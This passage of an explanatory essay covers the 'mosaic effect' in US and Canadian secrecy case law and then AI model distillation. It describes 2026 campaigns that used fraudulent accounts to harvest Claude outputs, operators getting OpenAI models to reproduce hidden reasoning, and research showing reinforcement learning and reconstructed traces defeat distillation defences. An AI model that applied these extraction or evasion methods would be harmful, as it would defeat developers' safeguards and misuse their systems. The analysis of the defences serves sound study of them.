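The result also depends on the judge. On 100 of the test tasks, replacing the usual adversary and judge with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 raised the original model's leak rate from 38.3% to 52.0%, though the three versions of the agent ranked in the same order. Gurung and colleagues also chose tasks that were likely to produce leaks. When they wrote a question that linked two documents, they had a model draft searches for it and discarded the question if none of the drafts contained the linking detail. They call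 the benchmark a stress test, and its rates probably overstate leaks in ordinary office work, where an observer might see only some of the searches or find them mixed with other people's. The comparison between versions of the agent is more reliable than any single rate.

Here the agent leaks the pieces and someone else assembles them. Gurung and colleagues contrast this with TOP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Qiao and colleagues in which the agent itself combines harmless information from several tools and puts a sensitive conclusion in its answer. TOP-Bench is closer to the case of a chatbot that reads the machine hall's three papers and reports that 20 machines are new.

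### Claims about government records that nobody has tested

The obvious next experiment would be to repeat Operation Mosaic with a language model and real government releases. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, discusses the subject in a thesis at the Center for Homeland Defense and Security. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* summarises her argument that AI can combine seemingly unrelated facts from many FOIA releases to reconstruct sensitive law enforcement information. The Act makes this easier because requesters don't have to explain why they want the records, so someone can split a large request into many smaller ones. She recommends that agencies use AI tools to assess the risk before releasing records.

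Seldon describes no trial in which a model tried to extract a secret from actual releases, though the danger she warns of is plausible and the Pentagon relied on the same reasoning when it took down its weapons-testing reports. An agency is well placed to run such a trial because it has copies of what it released and knows the true answers. It could give a model ten years of releases, ask it to name informants or predict operations, and count the correct answers and false alarms. It could then remove one document at a time to see whether the model still succeeded.

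Intelligence officers also make the mosaic argument from experience. In February 2025 the CIA sent the White House an unclassified email listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years by first name and last initial. One official said the agency hoped that leaving out full surnames would protect them. Fredman (2025), who had spent 36 years at the CIA and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, disagreed in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*. He argued that an adversary could identify officers by combining even partial names with public information. University records, travel data and social media could all narrow the list of candidates.

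Fredman is probably right about unusual names and wrong about many common ones, but his article gives no example of an officer identified this way. He also says that the number of CIA employees and the pace of hiring are useful to adversaries and in many cases classified. Anyone with the complete list could learn how many people the agency had hired in two years just by counting the lines.

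## How courts judge the mosaic argument

Suppose a reporter asks for the machine hall's power bill under FOIA and the agency refuses. Its lawyers will probably argue that although the bill looks harmless, a foreign intelligence service may already have other papers that make it revealing. They will probably add that a judge cannot know what those papers are, and so should accept the agency's opinion that releasing the bill would do damage.

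The first step means the judge gains little by reading the bill in private. The second is almost impossible to deny, because a foreign service "may" have nearly anything. The third is partly true, though the agency doesn't know everything the foreign service has either. Even if all three are right, they show only that the agency knows more than the judge, and courts have disagreed about how much weight that should carry in deciding a case.

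### How judges came to accept the argument

The third step comes from *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972). Marchetti had been executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director and had promised in writing not to reveal classified information. He resigned in 1969 and later proposed a book about his experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writings to the CIA before publication. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that requirement for classified information that was not yet public. The judges declined to review whether the CIA had classified a fact correctly. They reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on many others, so something trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the subject.

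That is sensible as a remark about expertise, but the case did not test it. The court examined no particular fact, and Marchetti had signed a contract. One of the three judges, Craven, disagreed. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable but let a challenger try to prove otherwise.

The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) recounts that the Supreme Court held in 1973 that judges could not review whether a classification was justified if it had been made by the proper procedure. In 1974 Congress went further than Craven had, amending FOIA to let judges decide for themselves whether records were properly classified and read those records in private. Judges went on quoting the Marchetti passage in FOIA cases, although the judge who wrote it was explaining why courts should not review classifications at all.

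The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) made the image of the mosaic famous. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. The agency's computers had searched for names on watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans over time. The Secretary of Defense refused to say whether the agency had acquired any particular plaintiff's messages. He invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit even if the suit then fails. The court agreed and compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of "bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information".

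The opinion also explains that a foreign government that had exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs would know which communication circuits each message had used. If it learned which plaintiffs' messages the agency had acquired, it could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. This is a good mosaic argument because it identifies the other pieces, who holds them and what they would reveal. The judges could follow it without training in intelligence, and they published it without revealing the circuits.

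The argument was weaker for SHAMROCK, a programme under which telegraph companies had given the agency international telegrams. A Senate committee had already described the programme at length, and the trial judge thought that confirming whose telegrams the agency had taken would do no further harm. In another lawsuit, the government had admitted acquiring six of a plaintiff's messages, but the appeals court held that this admission did not bind it in this case.

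Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief" and objected that it had ignored what was already public. He also pointed out that its "utmost deference" gave people suing over their constitutional rights less than FOIA gives anyone who is merely curious. Bazelon was right that the court had to consider the public facts, but they don't always favour disclosure, because a public fact can make the next one more revealing.

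Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, asked the CIA for the bills and fee agreements of its private lawyers. In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the records were exempt from disclosure. It compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which can help somebody place other pieces even if it shows nothing important itself. Later courts, including the D.C. Circuit in *Van Z. Krikorian v. Department of State* (1993), have quoted the opinion's statement that judges "lack the expertise necessary to second-guess such agency opinions".

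The Supreme Court endorsed mosaic reasoning in a case about MKULTRA, a CIA research project on brainwashing and interrogation that ran from 1953 to 1966. Requesters wanted the names of the institutions and people who had done the research. According to the decision in an earlier appeal, *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, 59 of the 80 institutions agreed to let the CIA name them. The CIA withheld the names of the other 21 and of all 185 researchers. Because it had already declassified the information, it could not use Exemption 1 and relied on a statute that required its director to protect intelligence sources.

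In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA director withhold institutions' names because an observer might use them to identify researchers. This inference is plausible and fairly easy to check. If a small college had only one specialist in the subject, naming the college would nearly identify him, while naming a large university might leave dozens of candidates. A judge could have asked how many candidates each of the 21 names would leave, but the Court left that judgment to the director. According to the Department of Justice's summary, Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed that intelligence often comes from "seemingly innocuous sources" and "unsuspecting individuals". Justices Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined a source too broadly.

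### Lists of unclassified titles

In a case about a compilation, the judge shouldn't need to guess what information an adversary has, because all the pieces are in the disputed record. Courts have still reached opposite results in such cases, twice over the same publication.

The Defense Department used to issue a *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, which listed research reports written for it. Some of the reports were classified, but the department had reworded their titles so that every title was unclassified. It then stamped the whole index of titles "Confidential." In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), Judge June Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. She did not decide whether it had classified the index properly, because in her view FOIA required it to release every separable part of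 the record either way. Quist reports that the department then released the whole index. If other judges had followed Green, classification by compilation would have been useless against a FOIA request.

Two years later, Judge Louis Oberdorfer of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, disagreed with that approach in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978). Halperin had asked for lists of the titles of two series of memoranda in which presidents since January 1969 had ordered foreign policy studies and recorded decisions. Officials conceded that releasing a few of the unclassified titles would do no damage, but argued that the full set would show a foreign analyst what had worried the White House and when. Oberdorfer accepted this and decided that he could not "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still have a list.

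Halperin, who had helped to design the memorandum system, replied that the list would mislead a foreign analyst because presidents made many important decisions outside that system. Oberdorfer regarded this as a difference of opinion about policy and declined to read the lists, even in private. But in a footnote he left open a future request for an edited list of the unclassified titles in scrambled order, if the government could not justify classifying that list. He evidently thought much of the danger lay in the sequence. If so, the agency might have been able to publish most of the titles safely, though he thought FOIA gave him no power to make it scramble them.

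The next case, *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), began when a newspaper reporter asked for four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units. According to Quist, an Army regulation stated that the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release all 672 ratings, observing that different people could get them anyway by asking for one unit each. The Department of Justice records that the appeals court suspended this order while it considered the case. The court then ruled for the Army, relying on sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always treated the information as classified.

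The trial judge had the stronger practical argument. Just after refusing the reporter's request, the Army changed its regulation to make the ratings of a single unit Confidential, which would have been unnecessary if only the full set were dangerous. The change stopped people from asking for one unit at a time, but it did so by classifying the parts, as Quist's rule would require. The ruling still had a lasting effect. In *Significant New Decisions* (1982), the Department of Justice told agencies that Exemption 1 could protect a sensitive compilation whose parts were not necessarily classified.

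The courts considered the *Technical Abstract Bulletin* again after the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, requested the issues from 1983 onwards. In the Third Circuit's *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), Judge Edward Becker rejected the reasoning that a court had accepted in 1976. He wrote that a compilation claim matters only when the parts are unclassified, so a duty to release every unclassified part would abolish such claims. He then distinguished the ways in which a list of individually harmless entries might do damage, which neither side had done.

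The order of the entries might reveal something, but the department could then remove the dates. The number of entries might eventually make the whole research programme "guessable". In principle, a court could then order the department to release as many entries as it could while keeping the programme obscure, but Becker left that number to the department. Finally, a knowledgeable reader might learn something from several reports on related topics. How much would depend on what each entry contained, so the department might be able to delete the summaries and release the titles.

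The two sides disagreed about how many entries had summaries. The committee's expert had looked at four of the 26 issues from 1983 and swore that very few reports had one. The department's expert had no copies of the issues, but a computer check of the department's files found summaries for 9,083 of 12,334 reports, or about 74%. (Issues averaged about 475 entries, so four would have held about 1,900, but the court thought the committee's expert had seen only about 475.) The committee also said that a significant number of the entries appeared in a government catalogue in public libraries. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to find out how many entries had summaries and whether the catalogue printed the same entries in the same form.

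Judge Leonard Garth dissented. He could not see why the summaries mattered if the titles alone could reveal sensitive information, as the majority seemed to accept. He had found an inconsistency, because the majority had said it might have to defer to the department even if most entries had no summaries. But the majority was right to want the facts. Counting summaries and checking a library catalogue require no intelligence training, and the department's prediction of damage was more believable if the entries contained a lot of information.

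The inquiry didn't help the committee much. The committee's lawyer told Quist that by the time the case returned to the trial judge, the department had replaced the bulletin with a publication that omitted some of the information. The committee argued that the department could obviously do the same to the old issues, but the judge refused to order it and filed no written opinion.

### Closed hearings and secret arrests

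On 21 September 2001 the chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, ordered his colleagues to close every hearing in cases the government had marked as of "special interest" to its terrorism investigation. Newspapers challenged the order in Michigan and New Jersey. The government made the same mosaic argument in both places, and in 2002 two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions within two months of each other.

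In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that terrorists might piece together small facts from the immigration hearings and that the government had a compelling interest in stopping them. It still struck down the order closing all the hearings in advance, though the government could ask an immigration judge to close a particular hearing and give reasons. The court pointed out that the detainees and their lawyers were free to tell anyone what had happened inside, so keeping reporters out did not reliably keep information from terrorists. It also feared that the government could use the same argument to close any hearing, including a criminal trial.

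The Third Circuit upheld the closures by two votes to one in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the ruling in which the judges worried about the absence of information at a hearing. Becker, who also wrote this opinion, held that the public had no constitutional right to attend. He admitted that the government's fears were somewhat speculative but was reluctant to question them. The government had argued that even a hearing about whether to close a hearing could reveal something. Judge Anthony Scirica, dissenting, thought that immigration judges could handle the danger case by case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003, leaving the conflict unresolved.

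The Sixth Circuit's approach seems better. Its judges accepted the FBI's view of the danger and asked whether the closure was a reasonable response to it, a question courts answer every day. But they were deciding whether the public had a First Amendment right of access, so their demand for a closely fitted remedy does not automatically apply to FOIA.

FOIA requesters seeking information about the same events had less success. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the names of people detained in the investigation, their lawyers' names, and the dates, places and reasons for their arrests. The D.C. Circuit let the government withhold everything under the exemption for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement. The majority reasoned that a complete list would give terrorist groups a composite picture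 of the investigation. A group might know that a member had disappeared, but not whether he had fled or been arrested. From the list, it could learn which of its missing members had been arrested and which members the government had not found.

Judge David Tatel accepted in his dissent that the government's views deserved deference and that it might be entitled to withhold some of the information. But he thought the majority had turned deference into acquiescence by accepting vague claims and filling the gaps with its own assumptions. The government had offered one explanation for several very different kinds of information. A list of arrests by date and place could plainly help someone reconstruct an investigation. It is less obvious how a list of defence lawyers would help, and the government should have had to explain that separately.

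### When the facts are already out

A requester may reply that the supposed secret is already public. Courts usually accept this argument only if the government has officially acknowledged the same information. In the leading case, *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit set three conditions. According to the Department of Justice guide, the earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information requested, match it, and have come through an official and documented release.

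In that case, a congressional report had disclosed where the CIA had a station. The requester still lost because he wanted information about an earlier period than the report covered. Under the same rule, if the machine hall's director said in a speech that 20 of its machines were new this year, the agency could still withhold last year's number.

The guide describes other rulings that were just as strict. One court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala, even though former officials had published books and articles about the agency's part in the 1954 coup. Another let the government withhold documents that it had lost during the failed mission to rescue hostages in Iran or had used as evidence in spying trials. In a third case, some State Department papers had been available on request at the National Archives before the department classified them, but the requester still lost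 because it could not point to any specific information that had become public.

Part of this rule is well founded, because an official statement can confirm what was only a rumour, much as the lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb article confirmed that its author was broadly right. If every leak forced the government to confirm the truth, anyone could extract a secret by publishing guesses.

The rule fits awkwardly with a mosaic claim, though. Officials who make the claim assume that an adversary has collected enough from all available sources to make use of one more harmless fact. When a requester points to the same sources, officials reply that books and news reports don't count. Both positions can be right if the adversary knows enough to use the new fact but would still learn something from it. A judge could reasonably ask officials why they think that is the case.

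Judges sometimes treat public information as a reason for more secrecy. One court deferred to the CIA's decision to withhold a budget figure because the figure, combined with what was already public, would reveal trends and allow comparisons. But in the bulletin case, the appeals court treated the library catalogue as a possible reason for disclosure. The two decisions are compatible because a title already listed in a catalogue, unlike a new budget figure, gives the public no new information.

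Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist had asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit required the agency to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as it could, and to let the requester test that explanation, before showing the judge anything in private.

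An agency needs to use such a response consistently. If it said "no records" whenever it had none, its refusal to answer would show that it had some. Answers to different requesters can also be combined. If a thousand people each asked whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages, truthful answers would together produce a list of its targets.

Official acknowledgment can defeat an agency's refusal to say whether it has records. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected such a refusal by the CIA over records about drone strikes. The President, the CIA's own director and other officials had discussed the strikes in public, so it was implausible that the agency had no interest in them. The CIA had to admit that it had some records and justify withholding them in the ordinary way, but it did not have to release them.

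Ryan Shapiro had more success in his lawsuit for the FBI's records about the mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI's affidavit did not explain how the bureau had decided that some files were unrelated to his request, or how it knew that others no longer existed. The court set aside part of the judgment for the FBI and sent the case back, without ruling on whether the mosaic theory was sound. Given the deference in the other cases, judges seem much more willing to question an agency about how it handles its records than about its predictions of harm.

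### How much checking judges do

Under the standard the Third Circuit adopted from the D.C. Circuit, an agency wins if its affidavits describe the withheld information and the reasons for withholding it in reasonable detail and connect the two logically. Evidence that contradicts the affidavits or shows bad faith can defeat them, but contrary evidence is hard to produce when a requester can't see the records. The Department of Justice guide lists people whose opinions courts have rejected, including a retired admiral, a CIA historian, and a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records himself.

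In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) graded agencies' submissions in Exemption 1 cases and compared the grades with the rulings. Courts upheld the agency's claim 76.2% of the time when the submissions were substandard, and the quality of the submissions made no statistically significant difference to the outcome.

Agencies may still have been right to withhold the records in the three-quarters of those cases that they won, since a careless official can write a poor affidavit about a real secret. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that quality has no effect. But the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it is hard to see how courts are applying that burden if so many poor submissions succeed. The figure covers Exemption 1 cases in general, but judges probably examine mosaic claims no more strictly, because they can learn so little from reading the record.

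Closer checking can change the result. Perlin describes a lawsuit by the *Washington Post* for about 2,000 documents, totaling 14,000 pages, on the failed rescue mission in Iran. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample of the material the Defense Department had withheld and raised doubts about parts of it. The department looked again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report that its filings had not identified as a published story.

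David Pozen argued in a 2005 article that agencies make mosaic claims that nobody can disprove. A requester can't show that an adversary lacks the other pieces. If the agency releases a record and no harm follows, officials can say that the adversary is hiding what it learned. Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely, although precedent is against him. Jameel Jaffer, who brought many secrecy cases for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected in a 2010 article that an agency could use the theory to withhold anything, because any fact could be a piece of some mosaic.

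Jaffer's objection applies to the claim that a fact *may* be useful to *somebody*. It is much weaker against a specific claim, such as the one about circuits in *Halkin*, which would not justify withholding unrelated information. An agency can therefore meet the objection by being specific, but the government usually answers that it can't do so without completing the mosaic for its adversaries.

That answer is sometimes right. The machine hall's lawyers could hardly explain in open court that the power bill, read with the delivery schedule and the staff list, reveals the number of new machines. But they could explain it privately to the judge. The Department of Justice guide confirms that agencies may submit secret affidavits if they first make as full a public record as they can. The opposing side, however, can't contest a secret affidavit. Halperin might have spotted a flaw in the officials'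 account of the White House memoranda that a judge who hears only one side may miss.

*Weatherhead v. United States*, which the guide recounts, shows how private review can work and how unsure courts and agencies may be about what outsiders already know. The government refused to release a letter from the British Home Office, and the trial judge first ordered its release. She then reluctantly agreed to read the letter privately, in case officials could not explain the danger without revealing the contents, and ruled for the government. The Ninth Circuit refused to defer to the government and ordered disclosure. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case when the requester revealed that he already had a later letter from a British consul on the same subject, which neither the two lower courts nor the State Department had known when they weighed the harm. Britain stopped insisting on secrecy,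 and the government released the original letter.

Perlin proposes making "may" more precise by requiring agencies to report probabilities. Suppose the machine hall's agency estimates a 50% chance that a foreign service has the delivery schedule and an independent 50% chance that it has the staff list. The chance that it has both, and so can use the bill to find the exact number, is 25%. The estimates might be poor, but a judge could at least ask how the agency arrived at them.

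### A stricter rule in Canada

Canadian prosecutors accused Mohammad Momin Khawaja of helping to prepare a bomb plot in Britain. Before his trial, the government asked the Federal Court to let it withhold parts of the evidence from him on national security grounds. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Khawaja* (2007), Justice Richard Mosley accepted that an informed reader can combine harmless facts. But he held that the mosaic effect alone usually does not justify withholding an item that appears innocuous. The government must give a further reason why that item would cause harm.

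Canadian law made it easier for Mosley to demand a further reason. The judge in such a case reads the disputed material and asks whether it is relevant, whether disclosing it would injure the country, and whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the injury. Exemption 1 has no comparable balancing test. Khawaja also had more at stake than a FOIA requester, who doesn't need a reason for wanting a record. But Mosley's demand concerns whether disclosure would cause any injury, so an American judge could make it without weighing anything against secrecy. It would fit the existing rule that an affidavit must be reasonably specific.

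### What a sceptical judge could ask

A judge could begin by asking what an adversary would learn, and expect an answer as specific as "the number of new machines" rather than "our capabilities." She could then ask which other pieces of information he would need and why the agency thinks he has them. For example, if he would also need a delivery schedule that is still secret, releasing the power bill is much less dangerous, and the agency may be able to protect its secret by guarding the schedule instead. The officials can answer in private, but they should have to identify the other documents.

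She could also ask what is already public, and in what form. If the electricity company publishes the same bill, withholding the agency's copy achieves nothing. But if it publishes only a yearly total, the monthly bills might still reveal when the new machines arrived. For a large set of records, she could ask whether different people can obtain them one at a time, and what the agency would do if they tried.

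An agency may only need to redact part of a record. The hall's name and address connect the electricity bill to the other papers, just as the sequence of titles revealed the timing of White House decisions. An agency that wants to withhold the entire bill should explain why deleting those details would not be enough. For example, the bill might still identify the hall if no other building in the district uses so much power at night.

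Finally, the judge could ask whether anyone has tried to assemble the mosaic. Agencies can fairly argue that software makes the second step of the mosaic argument more plausible, but software also makes the argument easier to test. The agency could give a capable model the public papers, first without the bill and then with it, and show the judge both answers in private. If the model finds the 20 new machines only when it has the bill, the agency has strong evidence. If the model fails both times, the agency could still win, but it would have to identify papers that a foreign service has and the model did not.

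## How ordinary answers add up to a copy of a model

A FOIA requester asks for records that already exist and may wait years for them, while an AI developer willingly sells its customers new answers to their questions within seconds. A rival posing as a customer can therefore request the pieces of a mosaic rather than search for them, and can choose each piece to suit what its own model still has to learn.

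### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Suppose a copier wants his model to get better at repairing faulty programs. He collects 100,000 of them, sends each one to the teacher with a request to fix it, and stores the answers. He can then run every repaired program and throw away the ones that don't work.

Then he trains the student to write what the teacher wrote. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The copier measures how probable the teacher's answers are under the student, normally with the cross-entropy loss:

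loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yt | x, y1, ..., yt−1)

Here x is the prompt, yt is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum covers all N tokens in the collected answers. If a short answer has three tokens and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.41 and the loss is 0.80. If the student assigned every token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. Training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next few answers, many thousands of times.

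Training the student adds up log-likelihoods in the same way that can pick out a secret code, but the software searches through possible settings of the student's weights instead of a list of codes. The copier never learns the teacher's weights, which stay on the developer's computers, and doesn't need them. The two models may differ in size and design. The student comes to resemble the teacher mainly on the kind of work the prompts covered, so a student that has learned to repair programs may be no better at chemistry.

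A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried. They had the resources to test the combination only on small models, where distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

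Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works because a student model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can reward it. Suppose the student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training allows 16 attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 1.6%, so the student will usually learn nothing from that problem. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 56%.

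Javaheri and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did for large k, but it improved single-attempt accuracy less. They explain that the cross-entropy loss is very high when a student gives a tiny probability to something the teacher is likely to write. Distillation therefore spreads the student's probability over many approaches, including some mistaken ones, and reinforcement learning then concentrates it on those that work.

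### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It said they obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

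MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on computer vision. DeepSeek had over 150,000, many about reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can steer another model's reinforcement learning. A model trained this way also gains an ability from replies that look routine, although this isn't strictly distillation because the model doesn't imitate Claude's text.

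The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might send in a month, but the exchanges were unevenly split. Anthropic counted only hundreds of accounts for Moonshot, so these must have averaged at least 3,400 each. In a typical prompt, the copier asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic notes that such a prompt "may seem benign on its own", but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

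Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check its conclusions because it didn't publish the underlying records, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Some of its evidence is weaker than it sounds. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but plenty of honest customers also switch that quickly. The match Anthropic reports between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public product plans is stronger evidence.

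Other developers and the US government have made similar accusations. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September, three federal security agencies issued a joint warning about distillation by Chinese companies. The warning covered six firms, including the three Anthropic had named, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

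On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to obtain the hidden reasoning of its models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted one pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The operators had got models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they did not break the encryption or reach stored conversations. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson points out that it gave no technical evidence for this.

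The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days, so a cap on each account's requests would have caught few of them. But OpenAI's case is only partly an example of the mosaic effect, because the company had meant to withhold every one of those traces. Each trace that a user obtained was a leak by itself, like a page that a reviewer releases by mistake. The mosaic effect arises when a copier trains a student model on thousands of them.

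### A mosaic of quantity

A collection can reveal a secret through the association between its items or through their quantity, and distillation depends mainly on quantity. The delivery schedule from the machine hall is of little use without the power bill, but a copier doesn't need to match one answer with another. He could lose any thousand of 16 million answers and still train nearly the same student. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power he has.

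Distillation still does more than bulk collection, because a student model trained on 100,000 repaired programs can repair programs that were not in any of the answers.

The keystone principle does little to prevent this kind of copying, because no single answer is a key piece. If a developer withholds one answer, the copier can request another that is just as useful. The developer can instead reveal less in every answer or limit how many answers one party collects.

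To enforce such a limit, the developer has to work out from clues such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing that thousands of innocent-looking requests belong together. The developer is therefore assembling a mosaic about the copier, who can gather his material without making any such links.

### What hiding the reasoning achieves

Developers limit what each answer reveals mainly by hiding the reasoning trace and returning a summary. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces. A full trace is useful training material because it records the steps between the question and the answer, while a summary only outlines them.

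*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by Xu Chao on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic has measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must fix 500 real faults in software projects. Student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

The 8.6-point difference is 43 of the 500 faults, which could matter a great deal to a company competing for the top of a ranking. But the summaries still produced a capable student. How much they improved it depends on its score before training, which Xu's article doesn't give. If the student began at 60%, for example, the summaries raised its score by 11.8 points, a little over half the 20.4-point gain from full traces. If it began at 70%, they produced less than a fifth of the gain from full traces.

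OpenAI reported a similar comparison in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained student models on programming and defensive security work, first by imitation and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than those that learned from summaries, according to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

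OpenAI also measured how often simulated attackers could extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. O’Shei reports that the success rate fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), which was written by software, reports that a second measure, for reasoning about the current request, fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

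A copier who wanted 100,000 traces and succeeded as often as the simulated attackers would need about 185,000 attempts at the old rate and 50 million at the new one. The extra attempts would cost far more money, and each would give the developer another chance to notice him. But an internal test covers only the methods that its designers thought of or had already seen. The operators of the July campaign had found a method that OpenAI called novel, and one new method that works reliably would make the 0.2% rate irrelevant until the company discovered it.

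Anthropic reports its progress by how much data copiers extract. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence suggesting that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is 10 to 100 times lower than before, which is also a 90 to 99% reduction.

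A developer can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who avoids detection would make this figure look better. Cutting the data by 90% may also cut the copier's benefit by less than that, because answers on the same subject overlap and a student model probably learns much less from the last tenth of a large collection than from the first. The figure also covers only reasoning, and a copier can still buy final answers.

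Xu's article describes the problems the defences cause for honest customers. New accounts can no longer edit the history of a conversation with some Claude models, so some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic's filters block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but a business that sends a million requests a month could still lose several hundred. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by filters that are at least that accurate. Anthropic has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing requests amounting to trillions of tokens. It admits that distillers are paying customers and that doing nothing would be easier for a developer.

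O'Shei objects that customers also need the reasoning that developers hide. When a model works alone for hours, its reasoning trace often contains the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone reading the trace can stop the model before it does damage. He concedes that traces aren't always reliable. Summaries preserve some of this warning, but customers can't check what a summary left out. The objection is serious because the developer withholds the record from the person responsible for what the model does.

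### How copiers can do without the full trace

Comparisons by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that hiding traces weakens a student model. Javaheri and colleagues argue that such a result can mislead when the student is tested straight after distillation, because a real copier would then train it further with reinforcement learning. They list an August 2026 risk report by Anthropic among the evaluations that tested students at this stage.

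Javaheri and colleagues first tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers make poor training material. They used three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Right after distillation, the students that had learned from altered answers did worse than a student that had learned from normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths, and those students did better than one that had never learned from the teacher. The harm to students lasted only at the highest strength, which made the teacher so bad that nobody would pay for it. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

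The next test used summaries. A weak model wrote an approximate trace from each summary and final answer, and a small student model was trained on these reconstructions. They didn't have to match the hidden traces, as long as the student could learn useful steps from them. In a trial with open models, the student at first did worse than one trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder sets of mathematics problems. On an easier set, training on reconstructions sometimes made the student lose more of its existing ability.

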